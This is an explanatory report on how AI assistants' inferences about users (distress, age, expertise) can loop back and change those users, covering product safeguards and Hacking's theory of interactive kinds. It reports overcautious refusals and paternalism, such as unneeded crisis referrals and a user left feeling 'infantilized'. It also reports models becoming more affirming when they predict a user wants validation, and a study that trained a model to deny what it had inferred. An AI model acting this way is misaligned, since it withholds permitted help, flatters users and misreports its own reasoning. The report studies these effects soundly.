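# Feedback effects when AI assistants classify users as vulnerable, at risk or a certain type

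## How can an assistant's guess about a user change the user?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or its provider, may conclude from a user's messages or account data that the user is in distress, is probably under 18, is a beginner, or is a certain kind of person. Any such conclusion is a *user inference*. It often changes how the assistant treats the user, which can change how the user behaves, and the new behaviour affects the next inference. Such loops are older than AI. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and the philosopher Ian Hacking later gave the name *looping effect* to the process in which classifying people changes them and the change alters the classification.

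In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student has used an assistant for months to edit her thesis. At 2 a.m. she pastes in a chapter and writes that she is "done". She may mean that she is tired, that the chapter is finished, or that she is thinking of killing herself, and the assistant has to answer without knowing which.

Rules for detecting suicide risk can resolve this kind of ambiguity in opposite ways. The flagging rules in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations about mental health, do not count "I can't take this anymore" as suicidal when the person is talking about a job, a relationship or stress. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents vote. The prompt for one agent lists the same words as an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and that agent is instructed to choose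 "suicide" whenever a text is ambiguous. Taking words literally is not a safe fallback either. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) notes that people who turn to chatbots in a crisis may express distress indirectly or through metaphor, or deliberately disguise it because of stigma.

### The loop, step by step

In this loop, the assistant makes an inference about the student and treats her differently, she changes, and what she does next becomes evidence for the next inference. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes much the same cycle in social media feeds and chatbots. The paper calls this a conceptual comparison and does not offer it as evidence that chatbots do harm.

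Inference differs from memory, although products often run the two together. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, use "memory" for facts extracted from what the user typed and "inference" for conclusions that go beyond it. "Her thesis is due in March" would be a memory; "she is at risk" would be an inference. Models go beyond the evidence readily. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and asked for things like a birthday gift, a description of the person's apartment, or the main source of stress in their life. A separate model then judged each claim about the person. Between 35 and 49 percent of the claims, depending on the model, rested on a stereotype or on nothing at all. (Some of these tasks practically demand guessing, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary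 chat.)

A *label* is a category applied to a person, whether or not the person ever hears of it. A *flag* is an inference about a user that triggers a set response, such as a crisis message or a restricted account. If the assistant flags the student, she gets a hotline number. But much of the change in treatment is less visible. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine frontier models and found that they became more affirming when they predicted that a user wanted validation. An assistant can also become more distant. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* reports this pattern and adds that someone who came to a chatbot to escape stigma may feel the withdrawal as rejection.

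The student then reacts, and her reaction is no longer independent evidence about her. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a long-term user responds to a version of the chatbot that the user's earlier behaviour helped to create. After a few months, the assistant is also drawing inferences about a user whom its replies have helped to shape.

An assistant's guess can seem to be confirmed even when the user hasn't changed. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* gives the example of a teacher who expects a pupil to do well. The teacher may set harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more, or may simply mark the same essay more generously. The prediction comes true either way, but only the harder exercises change the pupil. Similarly, an assistant with "at risk" in its context may interpret a student's joke about dying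 of footnotes as a second warning sign. A study that measures these feedback effects by counting flags will confuse changes in the user with changes in how the assistant interprets the user.

### Four ways the user can change

A user may change because she learns the assistant's label and adopts it. If the assistant tells a woman who is only exhausted that she seems to be in crisis, she may begin to see herself that way. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, argues that people may defer to a chatbot's account of their own experiences because it seems both like an impartial instrument and like another person. Her simpler example is Spotify, which sorts listeners into "listening personalities" such as The Connoisseur. Her argument is philosophical, but it has some experimental support. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, showed participants badly wrong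 algorithmic scores of themselves, and the participants' behaviour moved towards the scores. People do not accept every label, though. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chats. The users were more curious than distressed, and some wanted the wrong or misleading inferences corrected or removed.

The student may also respond to the treatment without knowing the reason for it. Suppose the assistant never mentions risk but stops criticising her argument and keeps asking how she feels. Her chapter doesn't improve, her supervisor is unhappy, and by spring she really is in trouble. Psychologists call this pattern *behavioural confirmation*: one party's expectation shapes how they treat another, who then acts as expected. Sometimes the person guesses, rightly or wrongly, how the assistant has classified her from the way it treats her. This is an *implied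 label*, since nobody states it. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 chatbot users and mental health professionals and interviewed 16 of them about refusals. One professional expected that a person who already felt hopeless would take a refusal to mean "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

After one unwanted crisis message, the student may instead hide, by avoiding certain words at night or taking her thesis to another product. Tang and colleagues interviewed one user who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after refusals. A clinician in the same study said that after she has had to escalate a suicide risk, clients tend to think, "Now, I'm not going to tell you anything." Lenders face a milder version of the problem. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), automated credit scoring can lead customers to rearrange their finances to suit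 the model, until the model no longer works.

Finally, she may get help and improve. Another user in the Tang interviews was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it "did the right thing". He said he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, and many users do not have services so close.

Both adopting the label and responding to unexplained treatment can produce a *self-fulfilling label*, one that was false or uncertain when applied and becomes true because it was applied. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen consider how a court could make a risk tool's prediction come true by acting on it. The court imprisons a defendant because the tool scored them as likely to reoffend, and the defendant then reoffends mainly because of the effects of prison.

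Hiding and recovery have the opposite effect. They can produce a *self-defeating label*, which becomes false (if the user recovers) or impossible to detect (if the user hides) because it was applied. These outcomes are very different for the student, but they can look identical in the provider's logs because the alarming messages stop in both cases.

These effects do not always go in the same direction. A user who learns that the assistant takes her for a beginner may feel insulted and start studying, and one who gets simpler explanations without knowing why may move past the beginner level sooner.

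### When the guess is wrong

A *false positive* is a person flagged as belonging to a category they don't belong to, such as a tired student who gets the suicide protocol. A *false negative* is a person the system fails to flag who does belong, such as a suicidal student whose message seems to express only tiredness. A rule that chooses "suicide" whenever in doubt reduces false negatives but produces many false positives, while a rule that exempts talk about work stress reduces false positives but produces many false negatives.

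The number of false positives depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all users who belong to the category. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 users in 100,000 are suicidal on a given night. A classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other users will flag 999 people who are not suicidal. Its *precision*, the share of flagged people who belong to the category, is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8 percent. Most people who enter the loop would therefore never have needed the treatment, so the treatment's effect on them matters a great deal.

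The way the assistant treats users can also change the classifier's precision. If some of those 999 people sink into despair because of that treatment, precision goes up, and the classifier looks better because it did harm. If the crisis message helps most of the 90, fewer people will be in danger when they are checked a week later, and the classifier will look worse. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a label is harmless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, however much the predictions influence the outcome, and shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

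Even when the guess is right, an assistant's response can be *paternalistic*, meaning that it limits or steers a person's choices for their own good without their consent. An assistant is being paternalistic if it refuses to edit any more tonight and tells the student to go to bed, but hardly so, if at all, if it mentions a hotline and carries on with the chapter. Paternalism is more hurtful when the guess is wrong. One user told Tang and colleagues that when he remarked on how alcohol affects people as they age, the assistant refused to give medical advice and suggested he see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and would have preferred the assistant to check whether it had understood him.

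### How long a loop lasts

The student's feedback loop might end by morning, or it might last beyond her degree. Li and colleagues distinguish three processes that people tend to confuse: adapting within the current context, retrieving stored information about the user, and changing the model's parameters.

An assistant bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If a student writes "I'm done" and the assistant responds with alarm, she may snap back. The assistant may then misread her irritation as agitation and respond with even more alarm. If the system saves nothing from the conversation, this loop ends when she closes the chat.

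Memory and account settings let a feedback loop continue. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot in which models updated a user's profile over eight rounds of conversation. Nine of the 12 models added inferred attributes at a roughly steady rate, about 5 to 15 per round, and the five that accumulated them fastest removed at most 5 percent of their earlier guesses. The pilot used only two invented users, and the prompt told the models to preserve earlier attributes, so it shows that guesses can accumulate but not how often they do.

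A stored label can be a problem even if it was accurate when the system saved it. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that vulnerability depends on how the user's condition combines with the topic, the pattern of the exchange, and technical features such as persistent memory, so the same user can be vulnerable in one conversation and not in the next. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which grades the vulnerability of users in real conversations, also defines it as a state that someone is in. Saving "vulnerable" in a profile makes it closer to a trait, and the system may still treat the student at noon in June as it did at 2 a.m. Restrictions can also limit how a user behaves. For example, an adult whom a provider mistakes for a teenager and moves to a restricted account has fewer chances to behave like an adult there.

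The slowest feedback loop operates across a whole population. A provider trains a classifier, the classifier changes how users write, and the provider trains the next version on what they now write. Computer scientists study this as *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the cycle as two alternating steps, in which someone fits a model and its deployment shifts the data. If students in real danger learn to write "just tired", the next classifier will train on those messages, and unless somebody finds out how the students were doing, it will learn to classify them as safe. This loop can affect users who have never been flagged. It does not repeat with every message, and Li and colleagues do not assume that an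 assistant learns new parameters from each conversation.

### Evidence from people, applied to machines

Most of the evidence on labelling comes from teachers labelling pupils, doctors labelling patients and courts labelling defendants, so applying it to AI assistants requires argument. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* uses the best-known classroom experiment as its main example. In that experiment, teachers spent eight months with the pupils they expected to "bloom", and set their work. The doctoral student, by contrast, can close the chat window. But she may talk to the assistant every night about her thesis, her health and her relationships, and Li and colleagues point out that an inference formed in one area can shape advice in another. It is not obvious in advance whether an assistant's labels should have weaker or stronger effects than a teacher's.

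Researchers have made little progress in testing this directly. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Each person got a model with access to their earlier sessions, one with a summary of their questionnaire answers, or one with no information about them. After the first session, people with either personalised model reported taking less of its advice than people with the unpersonalised one. That gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day, and several other changes over the week came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. But the researchers had told the models to use only what participants had stated. They call the effect of inferred attributes "an important gap", which includes the student's case.

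## What do assistants infer about users today, and what do they do with it?

Of the guesses assistants now make about their users, those about age have the clearest consequences. OpenAI runs a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page updated in November 2026, gives examples of the information the model uses: the general topics a person talks about, how and when they use the account, including the times of day, and how long the account has existed. When the rollout began in January 2026, OpenAI also listed the user's stated age, according to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's*.

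The result is either under 18 or 18 and over. It can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up, and it can change over time. An adult who has used the ordinary version for a year may therefore be moved to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026.

ChatGPT for Teens is ChatGPT with added settings, prompts and classifiers. It reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, content that promotes extreme dieting, and dangerous viral challenges. It also steers homework questions towards a tutoring mode, and parents with linked accounts can set hours when the app shuts down. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presents all this as default protection.

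OpenAI tells the user about the move by email and by a prompt in ChatGPT. The user can also see the category in the account settings, though the help page describes no way to find out which topics or hours led to it. To contest a category inferred from their habits, an adult gives Persona, an outside company, a live selfie or a government ID, or in Italy possibly both. Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only age information, and OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Verification is not available to every account.

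OpenAI predicts age partly from the topics users discuss, so the teen version's restrictions could make an adult wrongly placed in it seem younger the next time their age is predicted. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrects for this. A slower feedback loop is documented in Biometric Update, which quotes OpenAI as saying that deployment helps it learn which signals improve accuracy and that it uses this to refine the model. If OpenAI learns partly from verified ages, its corrections will leave out adults who refuse to verify.

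### Errors in both directions

In early 2026, TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* that ChatGPT had put "more than a few" adult subscribers in its teen version. One Reddit user threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. TechRadar suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage subjects could all cause the mistake, so the doctoral student working on her chapters at 2 a.m. would be at some risk of it. These complaints show that the error happens but not how often, because adults whom the system classifies correctly have nothing to complain about.

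The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, found the opposite error in its tests for *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent to drive them. ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts to the teen version, even when testers said outright that they were 13.

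In its replies, ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 and treated the user as a child, but the account system still treated the user as an adult. A parent who read those replies could easily assume that the protections were on.

The tests show that age prediction can miss a child who states their age, though a week may be too short for a system that relies partly on how long an account has existed and how it is used. The teenage category is also coarse. Among accounts registered as teenagers, the testers detected no difference between how ChatGPT treated a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old.

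Google has also tested models in the US that estimate whether a user is under 18 from search history, YouTube viewing and account age, according to Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, doesn't allow minors to use its consumer app. In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025), it said that its classifiers flag users who mention being under 18, that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors, and that it was developing a classifier for subtler signs. If such a system mistook an adult for a minor, that person could lose their whole account.

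### Distress

In September 2025, OpenAI was starting to route some ChatGPT conversations to a different model when it detected signs of acute distress, Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The conversations go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and OpenAI said that such models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that month that the switch happens message by message. A user may notice only a change in tone, though Turley wrote that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked.

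Since May 2026, a worrying conversation with ChatGPT has also been able to affect later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI stores them separately from ordinary memory for a limited time, but doesn't say how long.

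There is a strong case for these notes, because a question that looks harmless on its own may look very different the day after the same person wrote about wanting to die. On hard test cases spread over several conversations, OpenAI found that safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. It also scored the notes, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. But a factual note can still mislead the assistant in the next conversation, as could one saying that the doctoral student "said she was done". OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or dispute the notes.

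Other features bring in a third person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out an optional scheme for adults:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation.
3. Trained reviewers look at the case, with a target of under an hour.
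4. If they agree, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up, with no transcript.

This is the most open of OpenAI's distress systems. The user chooses it in advance, learns of the inference before anyone else outside the company, and can remove the contact at any time.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when a user threatens other people, human reviewers can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. At the time of that post, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The summary of the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of human reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages they have to read.

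Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and, since August 2026, eating disorders. To find out what triggers these alerts, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and wrote as teenagers in crisis for between a few minutes and an hour. No alert arrived, even when a tester posing as a 14-year-old asked for a plan to end her life.

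The institute's wider testing, which ran for weeks, triggered four alerts. Before the August launch, an account that had sent 541 prompts serious enough to need crisis resources triggered two, three hours and three days after the first such disclosure. After the launch, a second account with 251 such prompts triggered the other two, each within an hour of testing on that subject.

The institute concluded that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of any one conversation, but that conclusion rests on only four alerts. According to one of the emails, OpenAI had "recently detected a prompt" from the child, which sounds more like a reaction to a single message. OpenAI also replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent links the accounts. That could explain some of the missing alerts, but several of the accounts that produced none had been linked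 for longer. Whatever triggers the alerts, a parent can't safely assume from the absence of one that nothing is wrong.

### What the assistant says when it suspects distress

Most responses to distress stay inside the chat. The institute found that ChatGPT missed some needed referrals and made some unnecessary ones. Psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts should receive a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource in 77 percent of those cases before the teen version launched and 74 percent after. On the depression prompts, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63 percent to 3 percent. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts, though none of them needed one. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused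 the decline.

In the same tests, the share of replies to serious prompts that contained a question fell from nearly all before the launch to 13 percent afterwards. Before the launch, the questions were usually safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint right now. This change matters more for feedback effects, because an assistant that doesn't ask has to act on its guess without finding out whether it was right.

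Users can sometimes undo an inference with one sentence. One tester told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then wrote that it had all been a joke. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. A teenager who may be developing psychosis can withdraw the evidence in the same way. Correcting a wrong age classification is harder, because an adult misclassified as a teenager has to prove their age through Persona, an identity-verification service.

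Anthropic's system is simpler. *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a small model that scans active conversations on Claude's consumer app for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. When it finds them, the app shows a banner with ways to reach a helpline or a trained person. The model also responds to fiction centred on suicide, so a novelist may see the banner without having been judged at risk. The user sees at once that the conversation was flagged and can continue it. Such systems are not yet reliable. In November 2025 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on teenage mental health and found that they missed warning signs of conditions including eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

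### How many users show these signs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of sign, by share of weekly users and share of messages.

| Sign | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
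| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These shares are small, but the Youth AI Safety Institute puts ChatGPT's users at over a billion a week in September 2026. If the October 2025 shares still held, 0.15 percent would be about 1.5 million people a week. The three groups overlap, so the rows can't be added.

The percentages count people in whose messages a detection system found certain signs, so they don't measure how many people are suicidal or psychotic. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods and its users' behaviour change. It also says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of these rare conversations.

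Emotional reliance is the hardest of the three to identify, because OpenAI's definition covers attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, obligations or well-being, and most of that happens outside the chat. In OpenAI's sample exchange, the user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. Neither mentions reliance, but a perceptive user could work out that the model has picked up possible signs of it.

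OpenAI also reports that its October 2025 update cut undesired responses in these areas by 65 to 80 percent. This figure measures how well the replies match the company's own guidelines, but not what happened to the users who received them, which is the most important part of the feedback loop for this report.

### What the law requires providers to detect

California and New York require some of this detection for companion chatbots. California's SB 243, as enacted in October 2025, bars companies from running one without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect such expressions and to provide a similar referral.

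Neither California's SB 243 nor New York's law requires a provider to look for psychosis or emotional reliance. California's extra protections for minors apply when the operator *knows* that a user is a minor, so age prediction like OpenAI's goes further than SB 243 requires. It is debatable whether a general assistant counts as a companion under these laws. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, while New York's depends on whether the system is designed to simulate a relationship.

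From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The law requires them to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but the number of referrals will not show how many of the referred users were in danger or whether the referrals helped.

### Inferences that trigger no flag

Far more often, an assistant draws a conclusion and nothing visible happens. Some of these conclusions are stored in memory. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, in addition to a list of saved memories that the user could read and delete. The following month, in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison described asking ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and getting one with a sign for Half Moon Bay, near his home, in the background. He looked into it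 and got ChatGPT to print the profile it was using, which included his preferred style of response, highlights of past topics, "helpful user insights" and statistics on how he used the product.

The sign was harmless, and it revealed the profile. A profile that made ChatGPT gentler or less demanding would have been much harder to notice. Memory was also on by default in the teen accounts that the Youth AI Safety Institute set up in 2026.

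Assistants also guess users' expertise without telling them. When OpenAI introduced Study mode, ChatGPT's tutoring feature, in 2025, it said that lessons would suit the user's level, which the system judges from questions about their skill and from memory of earlier chats. Outside that mode, an assistant may give a shorter explanation to someone who writes like a beginner, and that person has no fuller version to compare it with.

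Detecting something about a user doesn't always change how the assistant treats them. ChatGPT for Teens tries to recognise when a student wants to skip the work on an assignment, and then suggests Study mode. In the institute's 80 test runs with Study mode off, ChatGPT made this suggestion 91 percent of the time but completed the assignment in every run. Before the launch, it had completed the assignment in about 80 percent of runs.

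### Reading the guess inside the model

A language model can carry information about its user without writing it down. As it processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Researchers can look for a user attribute in the activations by training a small classifier, called a *probe*, on them.

To build a probe for education, researchers collect conversations in which they know the user's level of education, run each through the model, and record the activations at a chosen layer as a vector *h*. For each level of education, they then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high when the user has that level. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe works on conversations that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain information about the user's education.

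Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a prototype dashboard, TalkTuner, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They trained probes on a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The dashboard showed these estimates beside the chat and updated them as the conversation went on.

A probe on its own shows only that the model's activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. So the researchers also pushed the activations towards "college" or "older adult", for example, and the model's answers changed to match. That is much better evidence that the model's internal estimate of the user influences the answers they get.

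The researchers then had 19 people try the chatbot with no dashboard, with one that displayed the model's estimates, and with one that also let them change the estimates. Participants valued seeing the estimates, which helped them spot biased answers, and the controls made them feel more in charge. The study was small and the model is now old. The probes were also trained on conversations that language models wrote while playing users of each type, so they may have partly learned how a language model portrays a poor person or a graduate.

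*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether users can correct such a guess by stating their identity. The researchers gave models conversations containing stereotypical cues about the user, then examined the models' internal representations and answers. The models inferred demographic attributes from the cues, and for some groups the inference persisted even after the user stated a different identity. The researchers largely corrected this by using a probe to push the activations towards the stated identity. Ordinary users have no such tool, and couldn't use one on ChatGPT or Claude because only the provider can see those models' activations.

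Asking an assistant what it has inferred about a user is not a reliable way to find out. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to answer as though it knew the user was female, but to deny knowing this when asked. The experiment shows that a model's account of how it treats a user can differ from how it actually treats them. It doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants conceal a guess, because the researchers created the mismatch on purpose.

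The table compares the main inferences by what the user can see, how long each lasts and how to contest it. "None described" means the provider's announcement mentions no procedure.

| Inference | What the user sees | How long it lasts | Means of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT age category | Email, prompt and a category in settings | Until a new prediction or verification | Selfie or ID through Persona, or an objection by email |
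| Routing for acute distress | The model's name, if the user asks | Message by message | None described |
| Safety summary | No view described | A limited, unstated time | None described |
| Trusted Contact notification | A warning before anyone contacts the nominee | A single notification | Human review before sending; the user can remove the contact |
| Parental alert | The parent gets a message | A single alert; no repeats in the 2026 tests | The teenager can unlink the accounts |
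| Claude self-harm banner | The banner itself | The current conversation | None described, though the user can ignore it |
| Saved memories | A list in settings | Until the user deletes them | Deleting items or switching memory off |
| Attribute in the model's activations | Nothing, without a probe | The current conversation, unless memory brings the cues back | Correcting the model in words, which may not work |

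## What are interactive kinds, and are AI user categories among them?

Some categories that providers apply to users have a name, a definition and a published count, while others exist only as numbers inside a model. Ian Hacking's work on classification helps identify which of these could start a looping effect. Hacking (1936–2023), a Canadian philosopher, worked on the subject from 1983, mostly through case histories of psychiatric diagnoses. He thought that the sciences that study people aim at a moving target, because people change in response to being classified, and some of what researchers knew about them then stops being true.

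Ian Hacking's "Making Up People" (1986) argued that a new classification can create a new way to be a person. "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995) examined how people changed by a classification change it in turn. Hacking later withdrew part of the theory, and what remains is easier to apply to AI.

### Quarks, microbes and hyperactive children

In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) calls "hyperactive child" an *interactive kind* because the category can change the children placed in it, and those changes can then lead experts to revise it. "Interactive" describes the category rather than the child, since all children interact with the people around them. Hacking calls "quark" an *indifferent kind* because calling something a quark makes no difference to it.

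An indifferent kind needn't be harmless or inert. Plutonium kills people, and almost all of it is made by people, but it has no awareness of how they classify it. The anthropologist Mary Douglas raised a harder case after reading a draft of the 1986 essay. She asked whether there is a loop between microbes and our knowledge of them, since microbes evolve resistance to the drugs we use against them. Hacking replied that microbes do respond to us, but not because they are aware of what we are doing.

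Hacking's 1999 account therefore depends largely on people being aware of how they are classified. But he didn't require every person to hear the label. He wrote that people may come to see themselves as a certain kind of person "if only because of being treated or institutionalized as of that kind". For example, schools once put children they described as hyperactive in special classrooms, with desks far apart, bare walls, curtained windows and a teacher in a plain black dress. Such a room affects even a child who has never heard the word "hyperactive".

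### New descriptions and new actions

Hacking also took an argument for why names matter from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man moving a pump handle up and down is pumping water, contracting certain muscles and perhaps tapping out a rhythm, all with the same movement. Anscombe's test is to ask him why he is doing it. He is pumping water intentionally if he can give a reason for it, but he isn't tapping out the rhythm intentionally if he hasn't noticed it. *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds* (Cooper, 2004) gives the similar example of someone in a kitchen who is cooking intentionally and getting in her flatmates' way without realising it.

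An action is intentional only *under a description*. Hacking concluded that the descriptions available to people limit what they can intentionally do or be, and that a new classification gives them more options. Before anyone had the phrase "emotional reliance on AI", people could talk to a chatbot every night, but they could hardly confess to emotional reliance, try to cut down on it or defend it as a way of life.

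Critics doubt that Anscombe's idea supports this much. Metapsychology's *Historical Ontology*, a review of a later collection of Hacking's essays, objects that he misread Anscombe, who wanted to show that someone who greets a friend by waving performs one action with several descriptions, not several actions. Cooper offered a counterexample to the claim that intentional action needs a description. Allen, in *Kind Behaving Badly*, rejects the counterexample and defends a weaker claim, that people acting intentionally must classify what they are doing, though not necessarily in words.

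Looping effects can occur however this dispute is resolved. Even if an action was possible before it had a name, the name only has to make the action easier to think of, talk about and copy.

### How multiple personality became a way to live

Hacking's *Kinds of People* (2007) calls multiple personality an easy, perhaps misleadingly easy, example. Around 1970, there were a few sensational cases of strange behaviour that had interested doctors in the nineteenth century but had since been mostly forgotten. Some psychiatrists started diagnosing multiple personality, and growing numbers of unhappy people developed the symptoms. At first patients had the symptoms the psychiatrists expected, with two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17.

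The larger number then became part of the standard description of the disorder, and therapists began drawing out further personalities, or "alters", as part of treatment. Psychiatrists also looked for a cause and settled on sexual abuse in early childhood, which the patients had supposedly repressed. Patients who knew the theory then recovered memories of abuse. In 1983 Hacking had said confidently that there would never be "split bars", where people with multiple personalities would meet as gay people met in gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

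The profession later renamed the diagnosis Dissociative Identity Disorder. It no longer expected patients to arrive with a set of entirely distinct personalities, and patients no longer presented that way.

Hacking sorts such a history into five interacting elements:

- *Classification:* the diagnosis itself.
- *People:* the unhappy patients who received it.
- *Institutions:* clinics, a professional society, weekend training courses for therapists, and the television talk shows that made multiples famous.
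- *Knowledge:* whatever experts and the public took to be fact, such as the claim that 5 percent of the population had the disorder.
- *Experts:* the people who produced this knowledge, judged it and used it on patients.

He includes false beliefs under "knowledge" because they can change people just as much as true ones. He admits the list is banal but says philosophers need it because they tend to write as if a name alone could change people.

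Institutions and experts can also conflict. Hacking recalls a doctor in Ontario whose patient announced that she had multiple personality. He asked to see her health insurance card and said he was treating the person named on it and nobody else. If he convinced her, she would probably become a very different person than if she had been treated by a doctor who believed in the diagnosis.

None of this means that the patients were pretending. Hacking separates the claim that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 from the claim that multiple personality was not then "a way to be a person". People who disagree about the first can accept the second. He thought both claims were true of multiple personality, but that only the second was true of high-functioning autism. He thought there probably were high-functioning autistic people before 1950, but they couldn't think of themselves that way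 or deal with their families and employers on that basis. For that to change, some children first had to be diagnosed with autism and then grow out of many of its difficulties. Adults with no diagnosis could then recognise themselves in these people, and the concept of autism widened.

These histories have no comparison group. The rise from two or three personalities to 17 fits a looping effect well, but therapists who were looking for more alters may also have used a looser standard when counting them. The split bar is better evidence in one respect, because it shows people organising part of their lives outside the clinic around the category.

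### Do only people loop?

Cooper disputes Hacking's earlier claim that human kinds differ fundamentally from *natural kinds*, such as gold or tigers, which the natural sciences study. She points out that classification changes plants and animals too. Because the law classifies marijuana as illegal, people grow it in attics and wardrobes, and the plants look different. Farmers breed from the sheep and pigs that judges name "Best in Show", which changes how later generations look.

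Hacking held that people differ because only they change in response to knowing how others describe them. Cooper accepts this difference but doubts that it is important, since only bacteria respond to antibiotics, and nobody concludes from this that bacteria aren't a natural kind. The speed at which people change doesn't set them apart either, because bacteria and viruses also change quickly.

Cooper also considers whether a kind that depends on ideas is merely subjective, and distinguishes two cases. In the first, a woman sees pictures of an ideal figure and loses weight, so she has really changed. In the second, the first Miss World looks plumper in old photographs now than she did at the time, but only because viewers have changed. Cooper puts multiple personality with the first case, because patients who had heard about animal personalities actually started barking.

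When an assistant merely starts reading the doctoral student's jokes as warning signs, she is in the position of Miss World in the photograph.

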